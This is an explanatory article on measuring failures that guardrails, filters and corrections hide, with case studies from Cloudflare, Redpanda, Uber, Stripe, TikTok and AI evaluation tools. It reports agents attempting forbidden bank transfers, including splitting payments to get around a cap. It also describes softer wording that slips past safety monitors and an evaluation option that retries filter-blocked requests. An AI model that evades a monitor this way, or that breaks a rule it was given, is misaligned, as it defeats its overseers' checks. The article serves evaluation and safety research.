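A check in observe-only mode records its verdict and changes nothing. Cloudflare calls this mode "flag" and lets customers choose it instead of "block" for each category of harm. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests*, which documents a product that routes AI traffic, calls it "detect" and recommends it for trying out a stricter rule or tuning one that blocks too much. Uber calls it shadow mode and runs every new policy this way on a sample of live traffic, then enforces the policy on a limited scale before enforcing it fully.

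The records from this mode can have gaps. If Cloudflare's service gets no response from the classifier, it lets the request through unevaluated when the category is set to "flag" and blocks it when the category is set to "block". An outage can therefore lower the number of flags or raise the number of blocks even though the model hasn't changed. A log should have a separate value for "not evaluated", so that nobody counts those outputs as passed.

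A check can also be in observe-only mode without its owner realising. Many chatbots stream their answers, sending them to the user piece by piece. On one of its two interfaces, Cloudflare evaluates streamed answers and logs the result but doesn't enforce it, so the user gets the full answer even if the category is set to "block". On the other, it holds the answer back, evaluates it and delivers it in one piece. A count of "block" verdicts from both interfaces would include answers that users received in full.

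Redpanda's logs show that it can be hard even to tell which blocks came from the check. When Redpanda evaluates a guardrail itself, its audit log names the guardrail and marks the call as denied. When the model runs on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon enforces the guardrail as part of the model call, and Redpanda's audit log doesn't attribute the block to it, so a count based on that log alone would miss those blocks. Customers have to look for them in the request's transcript.

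What the caller receives can also be misleading. When Redpanda blocks a request, an AI agent usually gets an error that identifies the guardrail, but a person using a chat client sees the block message as if it were the model's reply. Anyone who later grades those chats may mistake the block messages for refusals by the model.

Observe-only mode lets failures through, so teams mostly use it for new checks and for tests. For a chatbot, saving the original answer gives much the same information without showing that answer to anyone. With an agent, the saved record ends at the blocked command, so it doesn't show what the command would have done or what the agent would have tried next.

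### Recovering the raw failure rate from two samples

A check's log contains verdicts, some of them wrong, whether the check blocks outputs or only observes them. To estimate how often the model failed, people have to read a random sample of the flagged outputs and another of the passed ones.

In the 10,000-output example, the check flags 495 outputs and passes 9,505. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the flagged outputs and find 162 failures, and read 500 of the passed outputs and find five. They scale each result up to the group it came from:

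- failures among flagged outputs = 495 × 162 ÷ 200, or about 401
- failures among passed outputs = 9,505 × 5 ÷ 500, or about 95
- raw failure rate = (401 + 95) ÷ 10,000, or about 5%

The same labels give the check's sensitivity, which is 401 ÷ 496, or 81%. Reviewing only the flagged outputs would have put the raw failure rate at 4% and left the sensitivity unknown.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the five failures among the passed outputs, since each counts as 19 failures in the estimate. If reviewers had found three, the estimated raw failure rate would be 4.6% and the sensitivity 88%. With eight, they would be 5.5% and 73%. Labeling more passed outputs would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than labeling more flagged ones. Even so, splitting 700 labels this way between passed and flagged outputs gives a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 700 outputs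 chosen at random from all 10,000.

The sample of passed outputs also shows why flags fell by 40% in the earlier example. On average, 500 passed outputs would contain two or three failures if the model improved, and about 15 if the check got worse.

Reviewers shouldn't know which outputs the check flagged, because knowing can sway them towards agreeing with the check. Uber takes this precaution with a language model that helps label production traffic. The model receives the interaction and a description of what the agent may do, but not the guardrail's decision.

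It is tempting to skip the labelling and compare two checks with each other. Pal and colleagues warn that disagreements between a policy in shadow mode and the active one are not error rates, any more than block rates are. If a new policy flags 150 outputs that the old one passed, it may have caught 150 more failures or raised 150 false alarms. Failures that both policies miss don't appear among the disagreements at all. When its labelling model disagrees with the guardrail, Uber has the case judged independently, and it does the same with a sample of the agreements before it reports any error rates. (Each sampled agreement then has to count for all the agreements it represents, just as each failure among the passed outputs counted for 19.)

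### Attempted and completed violations

Running the same agent with enforcement on and off seems a direct way to measure the failures a check hides. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, did this in a simulated bank with Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, two older open-weight models. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting larger payments to get around the cap. Each model received 50 prompts in each of five categories, under three conditions. In the first, the model had no tools and could only reply in text. In the second, it could make transfers, and the bank let forbidden ones through. In the third, it could make transfers, but the bank blocked forbidden ones.

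Llama never broke the rules in its text replies, but with tools it attempted or completed forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the category. Yu and colleagues report that in the category that required some arithmetic before paying, Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. They conclude that enforcement, not the model's restraint, stopped nearly half of the unsafe attempts.

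That doesn't follow from their figures. By their account, the 82% comes from runs in which the bank blocked forbidden transfers and the 41% from runs in which it blocked nothing, so blocking can't explain why so few violations went through in the second set of runs.

The gap may come from how Yu and colleagues counted. A rate of 41% cannot come from 50 runs per condition, because it would be 20.5 runs. They give a sample size of 100 for this comparison, which they would get by pooling the 50 runs with blocking and the 50 without. If 41 runs in each set contained a violation, 82 of the pooled 100 would contain an attempted or completed one. Only 41 would contain a completed one, because the bank blocked the rest. The model would then have broken the rules in 82% of runs in both conditions.

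The design also gives reason to expect equal rates, because Yu and colleagues used a setting that removes randomness from the model's choices, and the conditions should be identical until the first forbidden transfer. But they don't mention pooling, and one of their examples is evidence against that expectation. Given the same prompt to move $2,000, the model made two transfers of $1,000 when enforcement was off and attempted a single transfer of $2,000 when it was on. If the model behaved differently before the bank had blocked anything, something other than blocking differed between the conditions, and comparing the two rates doesn't isolate the effect of blocking.

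The runs with blocking support the broader argument on their own. The model attempted violations in 82% of them and completed none, if the blocking was perfect, as Yu and colleagues assume. Logging attempts as well as outcomes would show that the model tried and was blocked, while a log of completed transfers alone would show no violations.

### Filters that act before the model answers

Some checks read the user's request and block it before the model sees it. The log then has a flag but no answer, so nobody knows whether the model would have refused anyway.

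Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested how often a model would refuse harmful requests on its own. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and wrote three versions of each with the same aim, worded indirectly, directly or bluntly. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, responded to every version eight times. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

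The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 297 of these requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they judged it against the original request.

Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests, setting each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Four of the monitors were classifiers that read only the text.

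| Monitor | Flagged, of indirect requests the model refused | Flagged, of indirect requests the model answered | Missed, of the 344 that softer wording got answered |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |

These monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to flag an indirect request when the model refused it as when the model answered it. The ratio was about 3 for three monitors that read the model's internal activations instead of the text. The overall pattern also held with a second model, Qwen3-32B.

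Karne's figures imply that Llama Guard 3 would block about 503 of the 647 directly worded requests. The model would have refused about 478 of those in all eight tries and answered only about 25. Because of this overlap, counting all 503 blocks as model failures, or as harmful answers that the filter prevented, would exaggerate the number twentyfold. Another 46 requests that the model does answer would get past the filter.

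The filter is still useful on the other 478, because a determined user may try more than eight times or use a jailbreak that works on the model but not on the filter. But to measure the model's own behaviour, a team has to run the model on a sample of the blocked requests, without showing users the output, and record what it does.

The overlap seems to arise because both the model and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne altered Qwen3Guard's internal activations along the direction that separates blunt requests from indirect ones, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the model had answered, up from 26%.

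Adding more monitors helped little. With the false-alarm rate held to the same 1%, all seven together missed 184 of the 344 requests, more than the best monitor missed alone. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This is a practical reason to review cases on which judges agree, as Uber does.

### Damage done by the correction

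Saving both the original and the final output also lets evaluators see whether a correction helped. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, audited corrections to a decision models make before using a tool. The model can call the tool, ask the user for more information, answer directly or decline. A check reads the model's internal activations and flags inputs on which the model seems about to make a known kind of mistake. The correction, called steering, then changes those activations to push the model towards another choice.

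On Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, steering raised the number of correct decisions from 264 to 319. This net gain of 55 combines very different results.

| Decision before steering | Flagged | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Wrong | 200 | 107 | 93 |
| Right | 93 | 41 | 52 |

Of the 93 wrong decisions that stayed wrong after steering, 46 became different mistakes. Steering also turned 52 of the 93 correct decisions it acted on into mistakes. It would have produced the same before and after totals if it had corrected 55 wrong decisions and left every correct one unchanged.

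Even a log of every change in the model's choice wouldn't be enough without the labels. In Li and Li's example, steering moves the model from searching for flights to asking the user a question. This corrects an error if the user forgot to give a departure city. If the user wants something the tool can't provide, both choices are wrong, because the model should have declined. If the request was already complete, steering replaces a correct choice with a wrong one.

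Steering broke 52 of the 264 decisions that were right to begin with, or 20%. Once the check had flagged a correct decision, the risk of steering breaking it was 56%. Even when the check acted only at 90% confidence or higher, steering still broke more than half of the correct decisions it touched.

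## Leaving a random share of failures uncorrected

A stored chatbot answer usually shows whether the chatbot failed, but the record of a blocked card payment doesn't show whether the payment was fraudulent. The payments company Stripe normally learns of fraud when the cardholder notices an unfamiliar charge and disputes it, sometimes weeks later. If Stripe blocks the payment, there is no charge to dispute, so it doesn't get that information.

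In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a 2015 conference talk about Stripe's fraud detection, Manapat described two consequences of blocking suspected fraud. Stripe can't tell how many of its blocks were right, or what share of all fraud it catches. It also has trouble training the next model. The frauds that the current model blocks are missing from the new training data, so the next model learns mainly from the frauds that the current one missed. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, a later Stripe talk, Senthil Nathan warned that new models would "forget" how to detect the frauds that earlier models blocked.

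Manapat gave a fuller version of the talk under the same title, and the technology site InfoQ posted it in 2018. In its example, a team trains a model on nine months of payments, gets good test results and starts blocking every payment that scores above 50 for fraud risk. A year later, the team trains a new model with the same method and the same amount of data, and the results are much worse. Manapat acknowledges that fraudsters adapt, but attributes a drop this large to the first model, which removed fraud from the data by blocking payments for a year.

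### Letting 5% through

Manapat's remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments the system would have blocked and wait to see which ones turn out to be fraud. The talk uses a made-up example of one million payments.

| | Score below 50, all allowed | Score above 50, released | Score above 50, estimated total |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
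| Total | 900,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

Each released payment has a weight of 20, because it stands for itself and 19 others that stayed blocked. The 4,000 released frauds therefore stand for 80,000.

- precision = 4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 80%
- sensitivity = 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 10,000) = 89%

Without the weights, sensitivity would appear to be 4,000 ÷ 14,000, or 29%. The weighted figures also give a raw failure rate of 9%, or 90,000 frauds in a million payments. If Stripe released no blocked payments, it would see only the 10,000 frauds among the 900,000 allowed payments, a rate of 1.1%.

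Pinterest's sampling of viewed content divides by a known probability in the same way, and the general method is called inverse probability weighting. Stripe also uses the same weights in training, so that the next model learns from data close to what Stripe would have seen without blocking any payments.

### Releasing fewer of the riskiest payments

Releasing the same 5% of blocked payments at every score is wasteful. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud, so releasing it will probably cost money and confirm what the team already believed. The team learns more from releasing a payment that scores 51, which could easily be legitimate. Manapat therefore recommends releasing many payments just above the threshold, fewer at higher scores and hardly any at 100.

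The system has to log each payment's score, its chance of release, what the model would have done and what the system did. The talk gives a small example in which four payments went through.

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
| :-- | --: | --: | :-- |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraudulent |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraudulent |

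The payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so the current threshold has a precision of 56%. All the fraud has a total weight of 6, so sensitivity is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. On the same log, a threshold of 62 would have had 100% precision and the same sensitivity, while a threshold of 40 would have had 60% precision and 100% sensitivity. Four payments are too few to draw conclusions from, but with millions, a team can test any number of new models and thresholds on one log.

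Such tests are limited because a log collected under one policy may not predict what fraudsters would try under another. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written at the travel site Booking.com, points out that blocked fraudsters tend to modify their attacks until something works.

Small release probabilities also make the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each released payment has a weight of 10,000. In the million-payment example, a single such payment that was legitimate would lower estimated precision from 80% to about 73%. Manapat describes Stripe's estimates of precision and sensitivity over a rolling 90-day window jumping whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the window.

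Stripe used the bootstrap to get a margin of error. The team drew payments at random from its log, putting each one back before the next draw, until it had a new set as large as the original. It then recalculated precision and sensitivity, repeated the process a thousand times or more, and measured how much the results varied. The margin calculated this way can be too small when payments are very rarely released. If none of the riskiest payments in the log happened to go through, the redrawn sets won't contain any that did.

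InfoQ's *Practicing Machine Learning with Optimism*, by the Stripe engineer Alyssa Frazee, says that the company released its highest-risk payments "approximately never". If that means a probability of exactly zero, no weight can represent those payments, and the estimates leave them out. (The article's sample code also describes the weight as the probability itself, when it should be one divided by the probability. On the million payments, that slip would turn a sensitivity of 89% into 2%.)

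The margin calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but card payments often aren't. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to choose at random, once per checkout session, whether to allow every attempt or block them all.

### What it costs to find out

Suppose a check flags 10,000 cases and the system releases 500 of them at random. If 400 turn out to be failures, the check's precision is 80%, give or take 3.5 percentage points, and the team has let 400 failures through to measure it. Halving the margin would mean releasing 2,000 cases, about 1,600 of them failures.

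The other 100 released cases are a benefit, since they are good payments that the check would have turned away.

The margin of error depends mostly on how many cases the system releases, not on their share of the flags, so a large system can release a smaller share. Releasing 5% in Manapat's example adds 4,000 frauds to the 10,000 that the model already misses, so 40% more fraud goes through. Releasing 0.5% would add only 400 and still give the sensitivity to within about half a percentage point. In the smaller system from the earlier example, with 495 flags, even releasing 5% would mean only about 25 cases, and the margin on precision would be about 15 percentage points.

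Manapat suggests setting a budget for fraud that is deliberately let through, such as $10,000 a month. If the average fraud costs $50, that covers 200 frauds. If 80% of the payments the system blocks are fraudulent, it could release 250 of them, which would give a margin of error of about five percentage points on its precision.

Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, recommends a version that exempts a random 1% of all traffic from a filter. A spam filter that blocks 75% of spam would still block at least 74% with this exemption. Google warns that the method becomes less viable with filters that block 95% or more, presumably because exempted spam then makes up a much larger share of what gets through. With a filter that blocks 99% of spam, a 1% exemption nearly doubles the spam people receive.

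For measurement alone, Google suggests exempting 0.1% or even 0.001% of traffic, and says that ten thousand examples are enough. That works for spam but wouldn't for fraud. Stripe's *How we built it*, a post from about 2023, puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000, so ten thousand random payments would contain only about ten frauds. Manapat avoids this problem by releasing only flagged payments.

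The same post states that Stripe's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, but doesn't explain how the company measures this. It also doesn't specify whether the fraud rate of about one in 1,000 includes fraud that Stripe blocked. If it does, failures and false alarms are about equally common, so at most half of the blocks could be right, as in the earlier example of rare violations. If the rate covers only fraud that got through, the raw rate is higher and so is the precision.

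Stripe's public accounts have become vaguer about the method. Senthil Nathan's abstract mentions two approaches to the problem, one of which Stripe found more effective, but doesn't identify either. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, an outside summary of what the company has published, refers only to "proprietary techniques" for estimating what would have happened to blocked payments. It is therefore unclear whether Stripe still releases payments at random.

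### Outcomes that arrive late

Even a well-designed release measures past failures. Manapat's example allows two months for disputes to arrive before using any data, and fraud can change a lot in that time.

Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that past outcomes and current risk scores alone can't guarantee anything about the current error rate. Until the new outcomes came in, the records would look the same whether today's automatic decisions were all correct or all wrong. So a team has to assume some limit on how fast the error rate can change.

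Deng's procedure lets a system approve or block payments automatically only if the error rate estimated from recent evidence is below a set limit. On one public set of card payments, the procedure allowed 84.4% of decisions to be automated when the error rate was assumed not to change, but only 5.4% when it was assumed to rise by 2.5% of the limit for each period the evidence had aged.

Deng's evidence comes from random audits, in which analysts review a known share of the cases that the system would otherwise decide alone. The cost is then staff time. In one period of the same test, such audits made up 308 of 798 reviews. (Deng simulated the audits using data with known outcomes, so the results don't show how accurate real analysts would be.)

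### When release is needed

Many AI systems can be measured without leaving any failures uncorrected. If a chatbot leaks its hidden instructions or explains how to make a weapon, the failure is visible in the blocked text. If reviewers read 500 randomly chosen blocked answers and find 400 real failures, they get the same precision of 80%, give or take 3.5 points, without any user receiving one. Releasing the answers would cause harm without helping reviewers tell whether they were failures.

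Letting an output through uncorrected adds information when the outcome depends on what happens afterwards. A payment is fraudulent if the cardholder didn't authorise it, which Stripe learns from a later dispute. A coding agent's command may look dangerous but turn out to be a sensible step in a longer job, or look harmless but do damage three steps later. The effects of recommendations can also depend on what a person sees over several weeks, so nobody can judge them from a single video.

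Manapat's point about checkout sessions also applies to agents. If the system releases one command and blocks the next, the result shows neither what the agent does when free to continue nor what it does under normal blocking. The random choice therefore has to cover the whole task, so each release is riskier than releasing a single command.

When the record doesn't contain the answer, someone may still be able to supply it. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes investigators who contact a small number of cardholders each day to ask about suspicious transactions. They choose the riskiest cases, which helps stop fraud but produces a skewed sample. If they also called the holders of some randomly chosen blocked cards, they could estimate precision without letting any fraud through. This is easier for a bank, which knows its cardholders,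 than for a company like Stripe, whose customers are shops.

### The ethical objection

Random release means letting someone be harmed when the system could have prevented it, usually without that person's knowledge or consent.

An experiment at TikTok shows how serious the risks of withholding a safeguard can be. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that the company began a test in 2021 that withheld a new safety feature from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people. The feature was supposed to stop the app from repeatedly recommending harmful material. Fortune (2026) reports that TikTok randomly assigned a 16-year-old boy to the group without the feature in January 2022. He died by suicide within a month. TikTok's internal review, quoted in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick,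 2026), found that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

It's impossible to tell from one death whether the feature would have prevented it. TikTok denies that its tests make the app less safe, and says that some users in them continue to get the original version. This defence has some merit when a company introduces a protection that nobody had before. It wouldn't justify letting a random share of failures through uncorrected when a check is already running, because that takes away a protection people already have.

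In other ways TikTok's test was worse than what Manapat proposes. TikTok ran it to learn whether the feature reduced the time people spent on the app, not whether it was accurate. The test removed the protection from a person's whole feed, whereas Stripe would let through a single payment or checkout session. It also included children.

One way to reduce the harm is to release only low-severity cases. Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, a policy page updated in March 2026, describes leaving up a small subset of rule-breaking posts to measure the effect of removing them. Meta acts on these posts after at most seven days and never delays action on severe violations, such as child exploitation imagery. These limits are sensible, though seven days is a long time for a post that goes viral in hours. Excluding severe violations also means that the results don't cover the cases where mistakes matter most.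 This is a small loss for a social network, because reviewers can still label severe posts directly, but it would be a larger one for a check on an agent's most dangerous commands.

A test environment can fill some of that gap. A team can copy the agent's working files to an isolated machine, let the blocked command run there and see what the agent does next. Nobody loses any data if it goes badly. But the result depends on how closely the copy matches the real system, and a test can't reproduce some outcomes, such as a cardholder disputing a payment.

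Consent is more promising for fraud than for most other harms, because a shop can agree to accept a few risky payments and the payment company can cover the shop's losses. Volunteers may differ from everyone else, but the estimate is sound for them if the system chooses at random among their payments. For other harms, the person who agrees may not be the person who suffers, as when a chatbot helps one user harass another. Companies can also ignore users' choices. New York accuses TikTok in a lawsuit of giving non-working safety tools to thousands of people who had chosen to use them (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*).

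A team can also cap the total harm, as Manapat's monthly budget does. This works well when the harm is money, because the company can add up the losses and repay them. It's harder to set an acceptable monthly number of threats or deleted files. The team also has to plan for the cap from the start. If it releases cases freely until the budget runs out on the 20th, later cases have no chance of release, and the estimate describes only the first 20 days. The team can avoid this by setting lower release probabilities from the start of the month, with a hard stop only for emergencies.

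## Scoring with a separate grader that never corrects

Random release lets a real failure through every time a team uses it. If a failure shows in the finished result, the team can use two checks to measure failures without deliberately letting any through. The first check guides the model and can block its work or make it try again as often as the team likes. The second is a held-out grader, which only scores the finished result.

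School exams also keep grading separate from correction. A student can use practice papers with answers all year, and the exam mark still measures what the student knows because the student hasn't seen the exam questions beforehand. If the student could hand in the exam, learn which answers were wrong and hand it in again, the final mark would also reflect that feedback.

### When the scorer decides whether to try again

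Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, includes a standard agent that works on a task until it submits an answer. According to UK AISI, if the tester allows three submissions instead of the usual one, the task's main scorer marks each of them, and the agent goes back to work after a wrong answer. The same scorer then both corrects the model and produces the benchmark result.

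Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails three attempts in a row is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so allowing three attempts instead of one raises its score from 40% to 78%. Three attempts can raise the score much less if the model still averages 40% on first attempts but finds some tasks much harder than others.

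| Where the 40% comes from | One attempt | Three attempts |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| A 40% chance on every task | 40% | 78% |
| An 80% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 40% | 50% |
| Certain success on 40% of tasks, none on the rest | 40% | 40% |

Real results tend to fall short of the top row. In the Aider coding results, a second independent try would have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 57.1% to about 82%, but the actual rate was 77.4%, even though the model had seen the test errors. The exercises it failed at first were presumably harder for it than average.

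Inspect's attempts aren't independent either, because the agent continues the same conversation after being told its answer was wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average with one attempt and 75% with three, as long as it never repeats a guess.

Several graded attempts are a fair measure if the model will get the same feedback in real use. UK AISI gives the example of an engineer who tries several times to fix a bug, using tests that show whether each fix worked. A hacker also finds out at once whether a password works. But if a chatbot's first diagnosis is wrong, nobody tells the patient to ask for another, so a medical benchmark should count the first answer.

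A score from several attempts needs to be reported with the first-attempt success rate, the number of attempts allowed, and the feedback the model received after each failure. Inspect lets testers replace its standard feedback message with their own, which could be anything from "incorrect" to a strong hint.

Inspect can also retry refusals. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* lists an option that repeats a request when a content filter has stopped the answer. By default, the option is off in the standard agent but allows three retries in a more elaborate one called deepagent. If a filter stops a borderline request half the time at random, it will stop all four tries only about 6% of the time. A tester who counted only final refusals would get very different refusal rates from the two agents, even with the same model and filter.

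People can also take Inspect's tests, and another setting, off by default, lets them check their score as they work. A comparison between people and models is fair only if both had the same access to the scorer.

### The turn limit in 3CB

The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark, or 3CB, tests how well AI agents can hack. In each of its 11 challenges, the agent has to find a "flag", a piece of text that proves it succeeded. The change log in Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* shows how easily a test can include graded attempts by accident.

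Each challenge limits the number of turns, or rounds of action, the agent can take. Until a fix on 1 May 2026, the Inspect version applied this number as a limit on submissions instead. An agent with a limit of ten turns could therefore submit ten graded answers, and the intended limit on turns didn't apply. The fixed version ends the run after the set number of turns.

Inspect Evals does not report scores from before and after the fix, so the size of the effect is unknown. It probably varied between challenges. Extra submissions hardly help if the flag is a long random string, but in one challenge the flag is the names of three users, some of them hidden or deleted, in alphabetical order. An agent that had narrowed the search to five names would have ten possible answers left, so ten submissions would guarantee success. The benchmark switched to Inspect's current standard agent on 21 April,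 ten days before the fix, so results from that period are the most obvious ones to rerun.

The original 3CB benchmark runs each challenge ten times and counts it as solved if any run succeeds. Each run starts afresh, so the agent never learns how an earlier run was scored. This scoring rule heavily favours the agent, because one with a 10% chance of success per run would get credit 65% of the time. The rule is still a reasonable way to measure hacking risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. Anyone with the logs can still work out the success rate of a single run, which would be much harder if the runs had influenced each other.

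### Stopping at the right answer

Early research on self-correction, in which a model reviews and then revises its own answer, had a similar flaw. Several papers in 2023 reported large gains, including about 7 percentage points on school maths problems and 15 on common-sense questions. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that these gains depended on the answer key. The earlier experimenters had compared each answer with the key and stopped the revisions as soon as the model was right.

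Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key, for up to two rounds of revision.

| Correct answers | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised twice, no key |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, trivia in several steps | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
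| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, trivia in several steps | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

When the answer key determines which answers get revised, the score can only go up, because right answers are kept and wrong ones get another chance. Even random guessing would look like self-correction. The common-sense questions have five options, so a wrong answer leaves four, and two guesses among those would succeed half the time. Guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it achieved by reviewing its reasoning. It would have raised GPT-4's score to 91%, well above the 85.5% it achieved.

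Without the answer key, the models also had to decide when to leave an answer alone, and they were bad at it. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues found two more problems with the earlier comparisons. First, the comparisons did not account for the number of responses each method used. A method in which several copies of a model debate each other scored 83.0% on the maths problems using nine responses, but taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Second, some studies put more of the instructions in the request for a revision than in the original question. In one writing task, a model given a fuller initial prompt scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered its score to 75.1%.

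*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey from 2024, concluded that self-correction works in tasks that can use reliable feedback from outside the model. More recent results are more favorable to models working alone. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models with no outside feedback. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and Mistral Large's from 35% to 65%. On average, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on these puzzles, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

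On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5% after revision, but 12.75% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues compared different kinds of question within the same benchmark and found larger gains where answers were easier to verify. They didn't compare revision with asking the model several times, so they don't answer Huang and colleagues' objection about cost.

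A model's own verdict is a poor measure of how much revision improves its answers. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o-mini review and revise its database queries once. The model's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, while its average confidence in the revised queries was 97%.

### Letting a coding agent write its own tests

Coding agents need feedback while they work, so hiding every test from them would make them perform worse. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent that gets its feedback from model-written tests, while the project's own tests stay hidden until the end. Sengupta tried it on 52 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software.

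1. A model reads the bug report and writes short tests that state how the program should behave.
2. The system runs these tests on the unrepaired code and keeps only the ones that fail, because a test that already passes hasn't captured the bug. It also throws out tests that time out or contain syntax errors.
3. The agent edits the code and can run the remaining tests whenever it likes. Its score is the share of them that now pass, and the score can drop to zero if the edit breaks something that used to work.
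4. When the agent has finished, the benchmark runs the project's own tests once. The result goes to the experimenter, not to the agent.

The design relies on the idea that reproducing a bug is easier than fixing it, so a model that can't reliably repair the code may still write a useful test. Sengupta calls a patch that passes the agent's tests "promising", never "resolved", because the tests may not capture the actual bug.

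*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that an agent-written test with a wrong expectation can send the repair in the wrong direction. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests by people and agents across more than 200,000 files and found that the agents' tests were about as demanding but more likely to give different results on different runs. Both faults can make the agent worse at fixing bugs, but they can't distort the final score, because the project's own tests don't depend on anything the agent wrote.

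With GPT-5.5, adding only the self-written tests raised the number of fixed bugs from 29 to 32. This is weak evidence that the tests help, because each configuration ran only once and chance made a larger difference elsewhere. One configuration was meant to let the agent's setup evolve, but it accepted no changes, so it fixed 36 bugs with the same setup as the control.

A more useful figure would be how often a "promising" patch passed the hidden tests. Sengupta describes this as the quantity to report, but the results don't include it. If 90% of promising patches passed, a programmer without hidden tests could mostly trust the agent's own judgment. If only half passed, the agent's tests would still be a useful guide but would badly overstate its success.

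Hidden tests can also lose their independence when developers use the scores to choose a configuration. Sengupta tried 13 configurations of GPT-5.5 on the same 52 bugs. A developer who picked the one with the highest hidden-test score would be selecting partly for luck, and would need fresh bugs to measure how well it performs. Training the model on a grader's verdicts removes the grader's independence more directly.

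### When both graders make the same mistakes

The main objection to a second grader is that it may miss the same failures as the first. Projects with their own tests can use those instead, but most chatbot answers have no such test. The second grader is then usually another language model, which may have learned from much the same text.

Suppose a model produces 100 failures. The check that guides it catches 80, and the system fixes those, so 20 get through. The held-out grader also catches 80% of failures overall, and neither grader raises false alarms. The number of those 20 that the held-out grader finds depends on the correlation between the two graders' misses, where 0 means the misses are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

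| Correlation between misses | Found, of the 20 that got through | Estimate after correcting for 80% sensitivity |
| --: | --: | --: |
| 0 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.21 | 13 | 16 |
| 0.56 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The usual correction for sensitivity doesn't help, because the 80% figure applies to failures in general, while the 20 that got through are the ones that were hard for the first grader to detect. At a correlation of 0.56, a team that followed standard practice would report fewer than half of the real failures.

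The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21. Three of the strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56, although they come from different companies. These correlations cover all wrong choices, not just missed failures, so the table is only an illustration.

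A standard formula turns such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ:

- effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The ten weaker judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three strong judges to about 1.4. Using a second grader from another company made little difference. Among the strongest models, errors correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 between Google models.

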